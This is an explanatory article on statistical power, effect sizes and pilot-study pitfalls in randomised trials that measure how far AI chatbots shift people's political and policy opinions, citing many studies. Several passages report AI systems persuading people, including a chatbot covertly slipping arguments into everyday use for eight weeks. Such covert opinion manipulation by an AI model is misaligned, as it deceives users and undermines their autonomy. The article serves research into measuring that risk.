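# Statistical power and effect sizes in human trials of AI persuasion tactics

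## What is measured when a persuasion tactic is tested on people

Persuasion trials are randomised experiments in which researchers try to change some people's minds, leave others alone, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Political scientists and psychologists have long used such trials to test advertisements, letters and doorstep conversations. They now use them to test AI systems too, both to learn how persuasive the systems are and to learn which tactics make them so. A tactic here means a way of persuading that someone can specify and repeat, such as supplying facts, telling a story or appealing to the listener's moral values.

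A trial of a persuasion tactic needs to measure people's opinions with and without the tactic. The tactic has usually been proposed because a theory recommends it or because it worked on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. Success with simulated users is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that the tactic changes people's opinions. Asking people how convincing the messages seem is not enough either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that such ratings rarely correlate with how far a message shifts opinion, and criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on ratings when it assessed the political persuasiveness of its o1 model.

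### How a survey experiment runs

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which the whole trial takes place inside an online questionnaire. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design on 76,977 UK adults.

1. The researchers recruit participants through Prolific, a platform where people take surveys for pay. Each participant passes a short writing test, reads a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI, and gives some personal details.
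2. The participant receives one political issue at random, answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains the answer in a text box.
3. A computer assigns the participant at random to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, or to a treatment group. Within the treatment group it also picks the AI model and the tactic at random. Some participants read a fixed text instead of talking to the AI.
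4. The conversation runs for two to ten turns.
5. The participant answers the same three questions again, rates the conversation and reads an explanation of the study.

The inference depends on random assignment. With enough people, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance. But if a tactic irritates some people and they leave before the final questions, the remaining treatment group no longer matches the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. They reran their analyses with each missing answer filled in from the person's earlier one, and the main results held.

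Trials need a control group even when everyone gives an opinion before and after, because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. They may think for longer the second time, or click less carefully. Many researchers also give the control group an equally time-consuming task. In the survey part of the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), control participants chatted with an AI about their impressions of autumn. These measures don't fully rule out the possibility that people who have just sat through an argument overstate how much their opinion changed, in order to be obliging.

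Asking people for their opinion before the persuasion attempt could distort the result if they then try to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs across six studies and found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. All six studies used online convenience samples, whose members are used to taking surveys, but so do most AI persuasion trials.

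### From answers to an estimate

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people are assigned to the persuasion (the treatment group) and 1,000 to a control group. After the conversation, the treatment group averages 53 on the 0 to 100 scale and the control group averages 50. The estimated average treatment effect is the difference between these means, 3 points. The persuasion could have produced this average by moving everyone 3 points, or by moving one person in ten 30 points and the rest not at all.

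Individual answers vary by far more than 3 points, and the standard deviation measures that spread. If it is 25 and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 25 points of the mean. Opinions on political issues often spread this widely, so nobody can see a 3-point effect by looking at a handful of participants.

A second trial with 2,000 different people would produce a somewhat different estimate, perhaps 1.8 or 4.1. The standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and the true effect that arises from chance alone. It depends on the standard deviation and on the number of people in each group:

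standard error = √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.8 to 5.2 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Researchers call a result statistically significant when an estimate at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. In practice, this means that the 95% interval excludes zero, as it does here.

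People misread statistical significance. A significant effect may be too small to matter, and a tactic that works well may produce a nonsignificant estimate if the trial has too few people. The confidence interval is usually more useful because it gives the range of effects that remain plausible.

### One effect in three units

The 3 points of the invented trial can appear in a paper in at least three forms.

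On the original scale, the effect is 3 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues call these percentage points, which readers could mistake for shares of people. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of 25 gives a standardised effect, d, of 0.12. Researchers use d to compare studies with different scales, but it depends on how much participants disagree. If their answers had a standard deviation of 15, the same 3 points would give a d of 0.20.

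The third form is the change in the share of people who support the policy. If anyone above 50 counts as a supporter and opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, a 3-point shift raises support by 4.8 percentage points, from 50% to 54.8%. If half the participants sit at 20 and half at 80, the same shift moves nobody past 50, so support does not change. The size of this change therefore depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff and how many people were close to it beforehand.

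Velez and colleagues report two real effects in all three forms. One comes from a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the participant's view on universal basic income, and the other comes from eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped such arguments into everyday use. They measured opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, which has four steps, so each step equals 25 points out of 100.

| Effect | Points out of 100 | d | Change in share who support |
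|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, opinions in a bell curve around 50 | 3 | 0.12 | 4.8 percentage points |
| Invented, two camps at 20 and 80 | 3 | 0.10 | none |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | about 12 (0.49 steps) | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| Velez and colleagues, eight covert weeks | about 1 (0.05 steps) | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |

The same conversation had an effect of 12 points on one measure and 21 percentage points on another. Part of the gap probably comes from the coding. The researchers treated neutral answers as votes against the policy, so a participant who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, counted as switching from opposition to support. The percentage-point figure is also based on one survey question, while the other two figures are based on an average of three.

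Relative figures can mislead even more. If one tactic moves people by 3 points out of 100 and another moves them by 4, the second is "33% more persuasive", but the difference is only 1 point.

### Three questions that need different samples

A trial can test whether a persuasion tactic works at all, whether it works better than another tactic, or whether its advantage depends on the AI model or the listener. A trial large enough to answer one of these questions may not be able to answer the others.

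The easiest question to answer is whether the tactic works at all, because the effect is largest when the comparison group heard no argument. In the hypothetical trial, the effect was 3 points, with a standard error of 1.1.

To find out whether one tactic beats another, researchers compare the two treatment groups directly. Hackenburg and colleagues do this when they rank tactics, leaving the control group out of the calculation. Researchers can compare persuaders the same way. The first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned participants to argue by text with an AI or a human. Two sensible tactics usually both work, so the difference between them is smaller than either effect and harder to detect. Suppose the tactics move people by 4 points and 3 points, with 1,000 people hearing each. The standard error is still 1.1 points, so the interval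 for the 1-point difference runs from about −1.2 to 3.2, and the trial cannot show which tactic is better.

Measuring whether the advantage depends on the listener is harder still. If the better tactic leads by 1.5 points among young people and by 0.5 among old people, the researcher must estimate the difference between those two differences from four groups of 500. The standard error doubles to 2.2 points, while the effect is still 1 point. The same arithmetic applies if the split is between two AI models instead of two age groups. Showing that a tactic works especially well for one model or one kind of person therefore takes far more participants than showing that it works.

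### What human-made messages achieve

Non-AI campaign research offers some reference points for how large an effect to expect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks, participants watched current campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement, and then rated the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a 1-to-5 scale (standard error 0.020), equivalent to a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error as large as the estimate, so it was not significant.

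Estimates from single weeks, with 1,000 or 2,000 participants each, varied widely. The lowest was nearly half a step in the wrong direction, and the highest, according to a later *Errata* note on the paper, was 0.43 steps in the right direction. Most of that variation was chance. Coppock and colleagues had to pool the experiments to estimate the average precisely, and even 34,000 people were not enough to determine which groups respond more. They estimated that Democrats moved 0.035 steps more than Republicans, which is more than half the average effect, but the standard error was also 0.035.

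Field experiments, in which campaigns contact real voters, give lower figures. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. For contact within two months of a general election, they estimated an average effect on vote choice of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Wherever the data allowed, they estimated the effect on people the campaign reached. They then added nine of their own studies with a door-to-door canvassing organisation. Those that measured opinion close to the 2016 election gave a pooled d of −0.005, with a standard error of 0.020. Kalla and Broockman note that one percentage point equals a d of 0.02 in an evenly split election, so these experiments are compatible with anything from a loss of about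 two points of vote share to a gain of nearly two. Their best guess of zero is reasonable, but the canvassing experiments alone could not have ruled out an effect that campaigns would gladly pay for.

Votes for presidential candidates are hard to change because voters know the candidates well and mostly follow their party. For ballot measures, which carry no party label, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 percentage points. Policy opinions can shift even more when measured right after the message. Chen and colleagues showed participants a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported college aid for undocumented students, and support for immigrants' access to such benefits rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had picked that video because it did unusually well in earlier work, so its effect is closer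 to an upper limit than to an average. Most AI trials also ask about policies and measure opinions immediately, so comparing their results with those for presidential advertising makes AI look more exceptional than comparing them with a good video on the same issue would.

Effects near the bottom of this range can still matter, because campaigns and AI systems reach so many people. If opinions form a bell curve around the midpoint, as in the invented trial, a 1-point shift moves about 1.6% of people from one side to the other. Among a million listeners that is 16,000 people, and if each of them switches their vote, the margin changes by 32,000. This calculation assumes that the shift lasts until the vote and that no opposing message cancels it. Both assumptions often fail. For example, Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early campaign contact had usually faded by election day.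 Coppock and colleagues still argue that effects as small as the ones they found could decide a close election, but they measured the effect of one more advertisement and could not tell how the effects of many add up.

The same calculation applies to the difference between two tactics. A campaign that has already paid to reach a million people gets the extra point from the better tactic at no added cost, and a chatbot's operator may be able to switch tactics by rewriting a few lines of its instructions.

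## How many participants an effect of a given size requires

A trial of 2,000 people can fail to detect a one-point difference between two tactics, even if that difference matters to a campaign. Researchers therefore calculate a trial's power before they run it. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. For example, if a trial has 80% power for a 3-point effect and the true effect is 3 points, about four in five repetitions of the trial would detect it. Because power depends on the effect size, calling a trial "well powered" means little unless the researchers state the effect size they have in mind.

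Researchers usually aim for 80% power and test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the stated size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher thought false alarms were the worse mistake. Someone testing whether a chatbot's tactic is dangerously persuasive might consider a missed effect worse. *Sample Size Justification*, by the psychologist Lakens, argues that the 80% default has no solid justification. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more participants.

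### The formula for two groups

A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, power is only 50%, because estimates from repeated trials scatter evenly around the true effect and half of them fall short of the threshold. For 80% power, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

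In a trial with two equal groups, or arms, the standard error is √(2 × variance / participants per arm), where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of participants gives:

participants per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect² ≈ 15.7 × variance / effect²

Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants, and one a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many.

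The table applies the formula to opinions with a standard deviation of 25 points, which makes the variance 625. The examples only illustrate where a difference of each size might arise.

| True difference | Participants per arm | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | A persuasive conversation against none | Does the tactic work at all? |
| 6 points | 273 | One written message against none | Does the tactic work at all? |
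| 2.3 points | 1,855 | A strong tactic against an ordinary one | Does it beat another tactic? |
| 1 point | 9,800 | Two good tactics | Does it beat another tactic? |
| 0.43 points | 53,000 | Tailored arguments against untailored ones | Does it beat another tactic? |

The 0.43 points in the last row is a published estimate of how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it personalises its arguments. A simple two-arm trial would need more than 100,000 people to confirm an advantage that small, while about 200 are enough to detect the effect of a conversation that shifts people by 10 points. The table omits tests of whether a tactic's advantage depends on the listener or the AI model, because they compare four groups instead of two and need even more participants.

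Often the budget fixes the sample, and researchers turn the calculation around. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a given trial would detect with the chosen power. With 1,000 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, it is 2.8 × 1.1, or about 3.1 points. Smaller effects are not undetectable, just less likely to show up. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of political scientists, gives a formula for the power itself:

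power = Φ(effect × √N / (2 × standard deviation) − 1.96)

N is the total number of participants in both arms, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. With N = 2,000, power is about 77% for a 3-point effect and about 14% for a 1-point difference between two tactics.

The formula assumes equally sized groups, which are usually the most efficient. A trial that puts 30% of people in one group and 70% in the other needs about a fifth more participants. An unequal split can save money if one group costs more per person. J-PAL's rule is to make each group's size inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per person, so if an AI conversation costs four times as much as a control task, the control group should be twice as large as the AI group.

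### What earlier answers save

Most of the variation in people's final opinions existed before the trial. Someone whose final answer is 80 probably started near 80. Researchers can remove much of this variation by including each person's pre-trial answer in the statistical model, a technique called covariate adjustment. If the pre-trial measures explain a share R² of the variation in final answers, the required sample shrinks to (1 − R²) times its original size.

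For the 0.43-point difference, adjusting for earlier measures with an R² of 0.5 cuts the requirement from 53,000 to about 26,500 participants per arm, and an R² of 0.75 cuts it to about 13,300. An R² of 0.75 means that earlier and later answers correlate at 0.87, so people have to answer very consistently. If the earlier measures are unrelated to the outcome, adjusting for them does not reduce the number of participants required.

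The reduction in sample size would be less useful if asking for opinions beforehand also weakened the persuasion. Clifford and colleagues found little sign of that in their six studies. But *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* later covered six classic political science experiments run on 13,163 US adults, and Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that effects in these larger experiments were smaller with repeated measurement.

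A small loss of this kind doesn't cancel the gain. With an R² of 0.5, the effect would have to shrink by 29% before a trial with an earlier measurement needed as many participants as a trial without one. Researchers who rely on an earlier measurement should still plan for a slightly smaller effect.

### What raises the requirement

If 10% of participants drop out before the final questions, researchers have to recruit 11% more people than the formula gives. Others stay but don't receive the treatment, because they skip the message or ignore the chatbot. Researchers can't just remove these people, since the control group contains similar people whom nobody can identify. They have to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, which dilutes the effect. In J-PAL's example, only half the treatment group takes up a programme, so the average effect falls by half and the trial needs four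 times as many people.

Trials of AI persuasion often test many tactics at once. Suppose researchers compare seven tactics with the same baseline tactic, and all eight are equally effective. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the seven tests. Each comparison is then tested at the 0.7% level, so an estimate must lie at least 2.69 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant. To keep 80% power, the sample per arm must grow by a factor of (2.69 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.6.

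Researchers who intend to correct for multiple comparisons need to use the stricter significance level when they plan the sample, as both Lakens and J-PAL advise. To detect 1-point differences, they would need about 15,600 people per arm, or 125,000 across all eight arms. Even without the correction, eight arms would take about 78,500 people, four times as many as a trial of two tactics. Adding arms therefore increases the required sample more than correcting for them does. The Holm correction is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni because it applies the strictest threshold only to the strongest result, then loosens it slightly for each result after that.

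The formula also gives only the number of participants. If a study uses a single text to represent a tactic, a huge sample can measure that text's effect precisely, but a claim about the tactic needs many texts.

### Why interactions are so expensive

An interaction occurs when the effect of a treatment depends on something else, such as the listener's age or the AI model. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated the sample size needed to estimate one in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He starts from an interaction whose standard error is twice that of the average effect, as in the earlier example of young and old listeners.

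If the interaction is as large as the average effect, the trial needs 2² = 4 times as many people to detect it with the same power. If the interaction is half as large, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the average effect's, and the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people. A trial with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size.

In that example, the better tactic leads by 1 point on average, and detecting this takes 19,600 people in total. The interaction is also 1 point (1.5 points among young people minus 0.5 among old people), but detecting it takes about 78,500 people. If the leads were 1.25 and 0.75 points, the interaction would be half a point, and detecting it would take 314,000 people.

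The factor of 16 rests on the assumption that the effect varies moderately between groups. Gelman treats this assumption as a default, though one reader called it contentious in the comments on his post. In one of his examples, a treatment moves one group by 40 and the other by nothing, so the interaction is twice the average effect and detecting it requires no extra participants. A tactic that works only on one kind of person would therefore be relatively easy to identify. But if researchers expect a tactic to work only somewhat better on some people than on others, 16 is a more realistic guide than 4.

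Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates how many people researchers need to show that an effect is smaller in one setting than in another. If 100 people were enough to show the effect in the first setting, researchers need 800 to show that it is 70% smaller in the second. By the same calculation, they need 1,600 to show that it is 50% smaller.

To show that a treatment's effect differs between two groups, researchers have to test the difference itself. Data Colada describes a common way to avoid recruiting the number of participants this test requires, which is to report a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an estimate of 2.3 points can be significant and one of 2.1 points not, even when the difference between them could easily be chance.

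### Choosing the effect to plan for

Every calculation so far needs an effect size, but nobody knows the true effect before the trial. Researchers can plan for the effect they expect, but they often expect too large an effect and so recruit too few participants. J-PAL warns that published studies tend to overstate what a similar treatment will achieve.

Some researchers fall back on the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, which labels a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. J-PAL notes that these labels come from laboratory experiments on undergraduates. They suit persuasion badly because, at a standard deviation of 25 points, even a "small" effect is 5 points, which is larger than many plausible differences between tactics. A trial needs 393 people per arm for 80% power to detect a 5-point difference, and that sample gives it only about 8% power to detect a 1-point difference.

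Lakens recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter for theory or for a practical decision. If the trial then finds no significant effect, an equivalence test may show that any effect is too small to matter. A sample planned around an optimistic guess at the effect size is usually too small to support that conclusion.

Suppose a regulator would restrict a tactic only if it moved at least one extra person in 100 from opposing a policy to supporting it. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, that takes a shift of about 0.63 points. The trial needs about 25,000 people per arm to detect that shift, or 12,500 if earlier answers explain half the variation. The regulator could reasonably have picked one person in 50 instead, which would cut the sample to about a quarter. Lakens accepts that the choice is subjective and that people with different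 interests will disagree about it. But once the regulator has chosen a threshold and explained it, others can judge whether the trial was large enough for its purpose.

Sometimes researchers can't afford enough participants. J-PAL advises postponing the trial if no feasible change to the design gives it enough power, partly because people may mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that the treatment doesn't work. Lakens thinks a small trial can still be worthwhile if someone has to make a decision with or without the data, since even weak data is better than a guess, or if other researchers are likely to pool the results later. The argument for pooling is fairly strong in persuasion research because many teams ask similar questions, but it depends on their publishing disappointing results too.

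### Simulation instead of a formula

The formulas assume a simple comparison of means. Real trials often assign people to dozens of issues, correct for several tests and use scales where many answers fall at the ends. In these cases, researchers can estimate power by simulation.

1. They generate an artificial dataset with the planned number of people, a realistic spread of opinions and a true effect of the size they want to detect.
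2. They run the exact analysis they plan to use on the real data.
3. They repeat both steps at least 1,000 times with new random numbers.
4. They count the share of runs with a significant result, which is the estimated power.

The same approach works for stricter questions. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* covers tests of whether an effect is large enough to be meaningful, not just different from zero. Such tests need more people. If the smallest effect of interest is 1 point and the true effect is 2, it takes about 2,450 people per arm to show that the effect exceeds zero and 9,800 to show that it exceeds 1 point.

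A simulation is only as accurate as its assumptions. If the researchers overestimate how well earlier answers predict later ones, the simulation will underestimate how many participants they need, even with 10,000 repetitions.

### Two plans from 2026

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people resist an AI more when they believe it favours the other political party. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's mind in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, one group received no information, one read a general note about AI bias, one read a mild warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party, and one read a stronger version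 of that warning.

The researchers planned to detect a d of 0.15 with 90% power, assuming an R² of 0.5. They estimated from simulations that they needed 500 people per arm, close to the 467 that the formula gives. They aimed to recruit 2,500 people to keep 2,000, because they expected to exclude people who held none of the six beliefs or used AI to fill in the survey.

They chose a d of 0.15 because it roughly matched a 25% cut in persuasion. In their pilot, the conversation had shifted beliefs by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.43, and a quarter of that shift is a d of about 0.16. They say they have "no scientific justification" for the 25%, but reasoned that an AI that lost a quarter of its influence would still be very persuasive. That is a fair reason not to look for smaller reductions, though it would support 20% or 30% equally well. Stating the target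 as a share of the persuasive effect does make it easier to interpret than d alone.

Two assumptions turned out to be wrong. The final model explained only 16% of the variation instead of 50%, probably because the researchers had selected people who already agreed with the misconception, so their earlier answers hardly differed. This raised the standard error to 0.056 and lowered the power to detect a d of 0.15 from about 90% to about 76%. The conversation also worked better than in the pilot, with a shift of 1.20 points in the group that saw no information. A 25% cut in that shift was therefore a d of about 0.2, a larger effect than planned, which compensated for the lost precision.

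The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%, and the lighter one by 23%. The trial was large enough to show that each warning worked, but not to show which worked better. The two effects differ by a d of about 0.05. If that were the true difference, detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 5,700 people per arm instead of 536. The researchers also found no significant differences between topics or parties, as one would expect at this sample size even if moderate differences existed.

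Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure reduces AI persuasion in 1,500 UK adults. All of them talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. A third saw no label, a third saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that label, read that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and saw its instructions. The researchers picked policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. A larger persuasive effect made it easier to detect a reduction, but the results may not apply to issues on which people are harder to persuade.

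They planned for an effect size (d) of 0.20, assumed that earlier opinions would explain 45% of the variation, and tested at the 2.5% significance level to allow for the Holm correction. With 1,500 people, that gave 97.8% power for each main comparison. Their 4,000 simulations, which also modelled differences between issues, gave power of 98.8% and 98.5%, so the simpler calculation was accurate enough.

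The trial had 500 people per arm, though about 260 would have been enough for 80% power. The researchers needed the larger sample because they also wanted to be able to show that the plain AI label made no meaningful difference, which they defined as less than 3.7 points either way. With 1,500 people, that equivalence test had 89.4% power.

In explaining their sample size, the researchers do not say why they chose an effect size of 0.20. It is Cohen's "small" effect, and it equals 4.9 points at the standard deviation of 24.5 from their pilot. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, so the researchers had in effect planned to detect a reduction of almost two fifths in that shift. Disclosing the intent and instructions reduced the shift by more, 6.8 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.2.

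The UK trial's precision was close to what was planned. Final opinions varied more than in the pilot, with a standard deviation of 27.1, but the model explained slightly more of the variation than expected. If the disclosure had removed only a quarter of the shift, as DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for, the trial would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting the reduction at the 2.5% level.

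## Why a small pilot can give false reassurance

Both 2026 trials followed a pilot, which is a small trial run, often with 100 people or fewer. If a small pilot finds no significant effect, that doesn't show that the tactic is harmless, and an apparently large effect doesn't show that a modest main trial will be enough, though a team may draw either conclusion.

Suppose a team tries a persuasion tactic on 50 people, with another 50 as a control group. Opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the tactic shifts them by 5 points. The standard error is √(25²/50 + 25²/50) = 5 points, as large as the effect itself. The team therefore has a 17% chance of a significant result, by the power formula in the previous section. About five in six such pilots will find no significant effect even though the tactic works.

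### What a null result leaves open

In this pilot, an estimate has to reach 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points to be significant. If the team gets an estimate of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from −6.8 to 12.8, which is compatible with a backlash, no effect, or an effect as large as the 12.6-point shift that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured. Even if the estimate matches the true effect of 5 points, the interval runs from −4.8 to 14.8 and the result isn't significant. One pilot in six will give an estimate below zero, even though the true effect is positive.

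Adjusting for earlier opinions helps, but not enough. Power rises from 17% to 29% if those opinions explain half the variation in final answers, and to about 52% if they explain three quarters.

### The pilots that reach significance

One pilot in six produces a significant result, but that result also misleads, because it overstates the effect. Only estimates of at least 9.8 points count as significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is nearly twice the true effect or more. The significant estimates average about 12.5 points.

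Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose two measures of this problem in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. Here it is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5. The wrong-sign rate, which they call Type S error, is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both depend only on the true effect, the standard error and the significance threshold. Researchers can compute them by simulating many repetitions of the trial and keeping the significant ones.

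The table does this for pilots with 50 people per arm. The smaller effects are typical of comparisons between two tactics.

| True effect | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 52% | 13.9 points | 1.4 | almost none |
| 5 points | 17% | 12.5 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2.3 points | 7% | 11.9 points | 5.2 | 10% |
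| 1 point | 5% | 11.7 points | 12 | 28% |

The average significant estimate stays around 12 points from row to row, whether the true effect is 1 point or 5, so a team can learn very little about the size of the effect from the size of a significant estimate. In the last row, a team with a significant result has also picked the worse of two tactics more than a quarter of the time. Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average.

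To use these measures on a real study, researchers need a plausible value for the true effect from outside that study. If they plug in the pilot's own estimate of 12.5 points, the pilot will seem to have had good power. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Polls had moved by only 7 percentage points during the election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 percentage points a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would overstate the size of the true difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

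Lakens (2025) criticizes these measures in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He calls the wrong-sign rate conceptually incoherent and says it adds nothing to ordinary error rates. To explain inflated estimates, he would rather teach people about the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. In a reply published with the post, Gelman still recommends both measures, mainly for understanding results selected for being significant. The dispute doesn't affect the pilot example much. Its critical effect size is 9.8 points, so any significant estimate of a 5-point effect must be far too large.

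### Planning the main trial on the pilot

Suppose the team assumes that its 12.5-point estimate is the true effect and plans a main trial with 80% power to detect it. The formula gives 63 people per arm. But the true effect is 5 points, which requires 393 per arm. With 63, the trial has only about 20% power, so about four times out of five it will find nothing significant. That result will look like a failed replication, and people may conclude that the tactic never worked.

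Pilots without a significant result are no better for planning. In this example, the middle half of all pilots give estimates between 1.6 and 8.4 points, which lead to required samples from about 3,700 people per arm down to 140. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a moderate error in the estimate changes the sample size enormously. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results*, prove that the sample size calculated from a pilot has no finite average, because estimates close to zero require extremely large trials. They also reviewed 580 political science preregistrations from 2024 that discussed sample size. In 84 (14.5%), researchers took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study, and in 246 they gave no source for their assumptions.

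Teams drop planned trials they can't afford. *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* (Albers and Lakens, 2018) calls the result follow-up bias. If the team in the example can pay for at most 200 people per arm, it will go ahead only when the pilot's estimate is at least 7 points. That happens in about a third of pilots, and their estimates average 10.3 points. The main trials planned on those estimates have about 31% power on average, instead of the intended 80%. This selection happens because of the team's budget, even if journals publish every result.

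Albers and Lakens also warn against planning with η², a common measure of the share of variation that a treatment explains. In small samples, chance differences between the groups inflate η². With 100 people and a tactic that does nothing, it still averages about 1%, which corresponds to a d of 0.2, as large as the real effect in the example.

Some teams run the main trial only if the pilot looks promising without being significant, with an estimate between one and two standard errors from zero, which here means between 5 and 10 points. Half of all pilots give less than 5 points, so the team would abandon a working tactic half the time. When the team goes ahead, the formula will give a sample size between 98 and 393 people per arm. Liu and Yamamoto point out that the team could have worked out that range before running the pilot. It depends only on the size of the pilot and the rule for continuing.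 Since the trial needs 393 people per arm, almost every trial run under this rule will be too small.

Using someone else's published estimate doesn't avoid the problem. *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) explains that if journals publish only significant results, published effects are too large on average, so replications planned from them have too few participants.

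Liu and Yamamoto, like Lakens, recommend planning a trial around the smallest effect that would matter. Gelman and Carlin are less keen on this, because that effect may be much larger than any likely effect. If an advantage would matter only if it were at least 5 points, but two tactics probably differ by 1 point, a trial planned for 5 points has little chance of detecting the real difference, and a significant result would badly exaggerate it. This objection is strongest when researchers want to discover and measure a difference. If they want to know whether the difference is big enough to act on, the same trial can be useful because it may rule out a 5-point advantage.

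### Other ways a reassuring result can mislead

A tactic can have a small average effect even if it strongly affects a few people. If it moves one person in 20 by 40 points and doesn't move anyone else, the average effect is only 2 points, and the pilot has about a 7% chance of detecting it.

Counting strong reactions directly doesn't help much in a small sample. Suppose 60 people talk to a chatbot and none becomes seriously distressed. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is just under 5%. Among a million users, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 seriously distressed people. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people in the sample, so researchers would need about 3,000 people without a single case to bring it down to one in 1,000.

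Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) show how varied reactions can be in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Participants rated factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale, read an AI's response and rated them again. On average, they moved towards the AI's position by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. But in 22% of cases they didn't move at all, in 19% they moved away from the AI's position, and a small cluster moved by around 50 points. Some of the movement away came from people misreading the AI. When Wu and colleagues measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12%. All participants saw AI responses, so the study can't show how much of the remaining movement came from people giving a slightly different answer the second time.

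A pilot can also give false reassurance because of the particular message it used. Suppose messages using some tactic have an average true effect of 5 points, but the effects of individual messages vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. About one message in ten then has no effect or shifts people's views in the opposite direction. If the team happened to choose one of those, testing it on more people wouldn't reveal the tactic's average effect.

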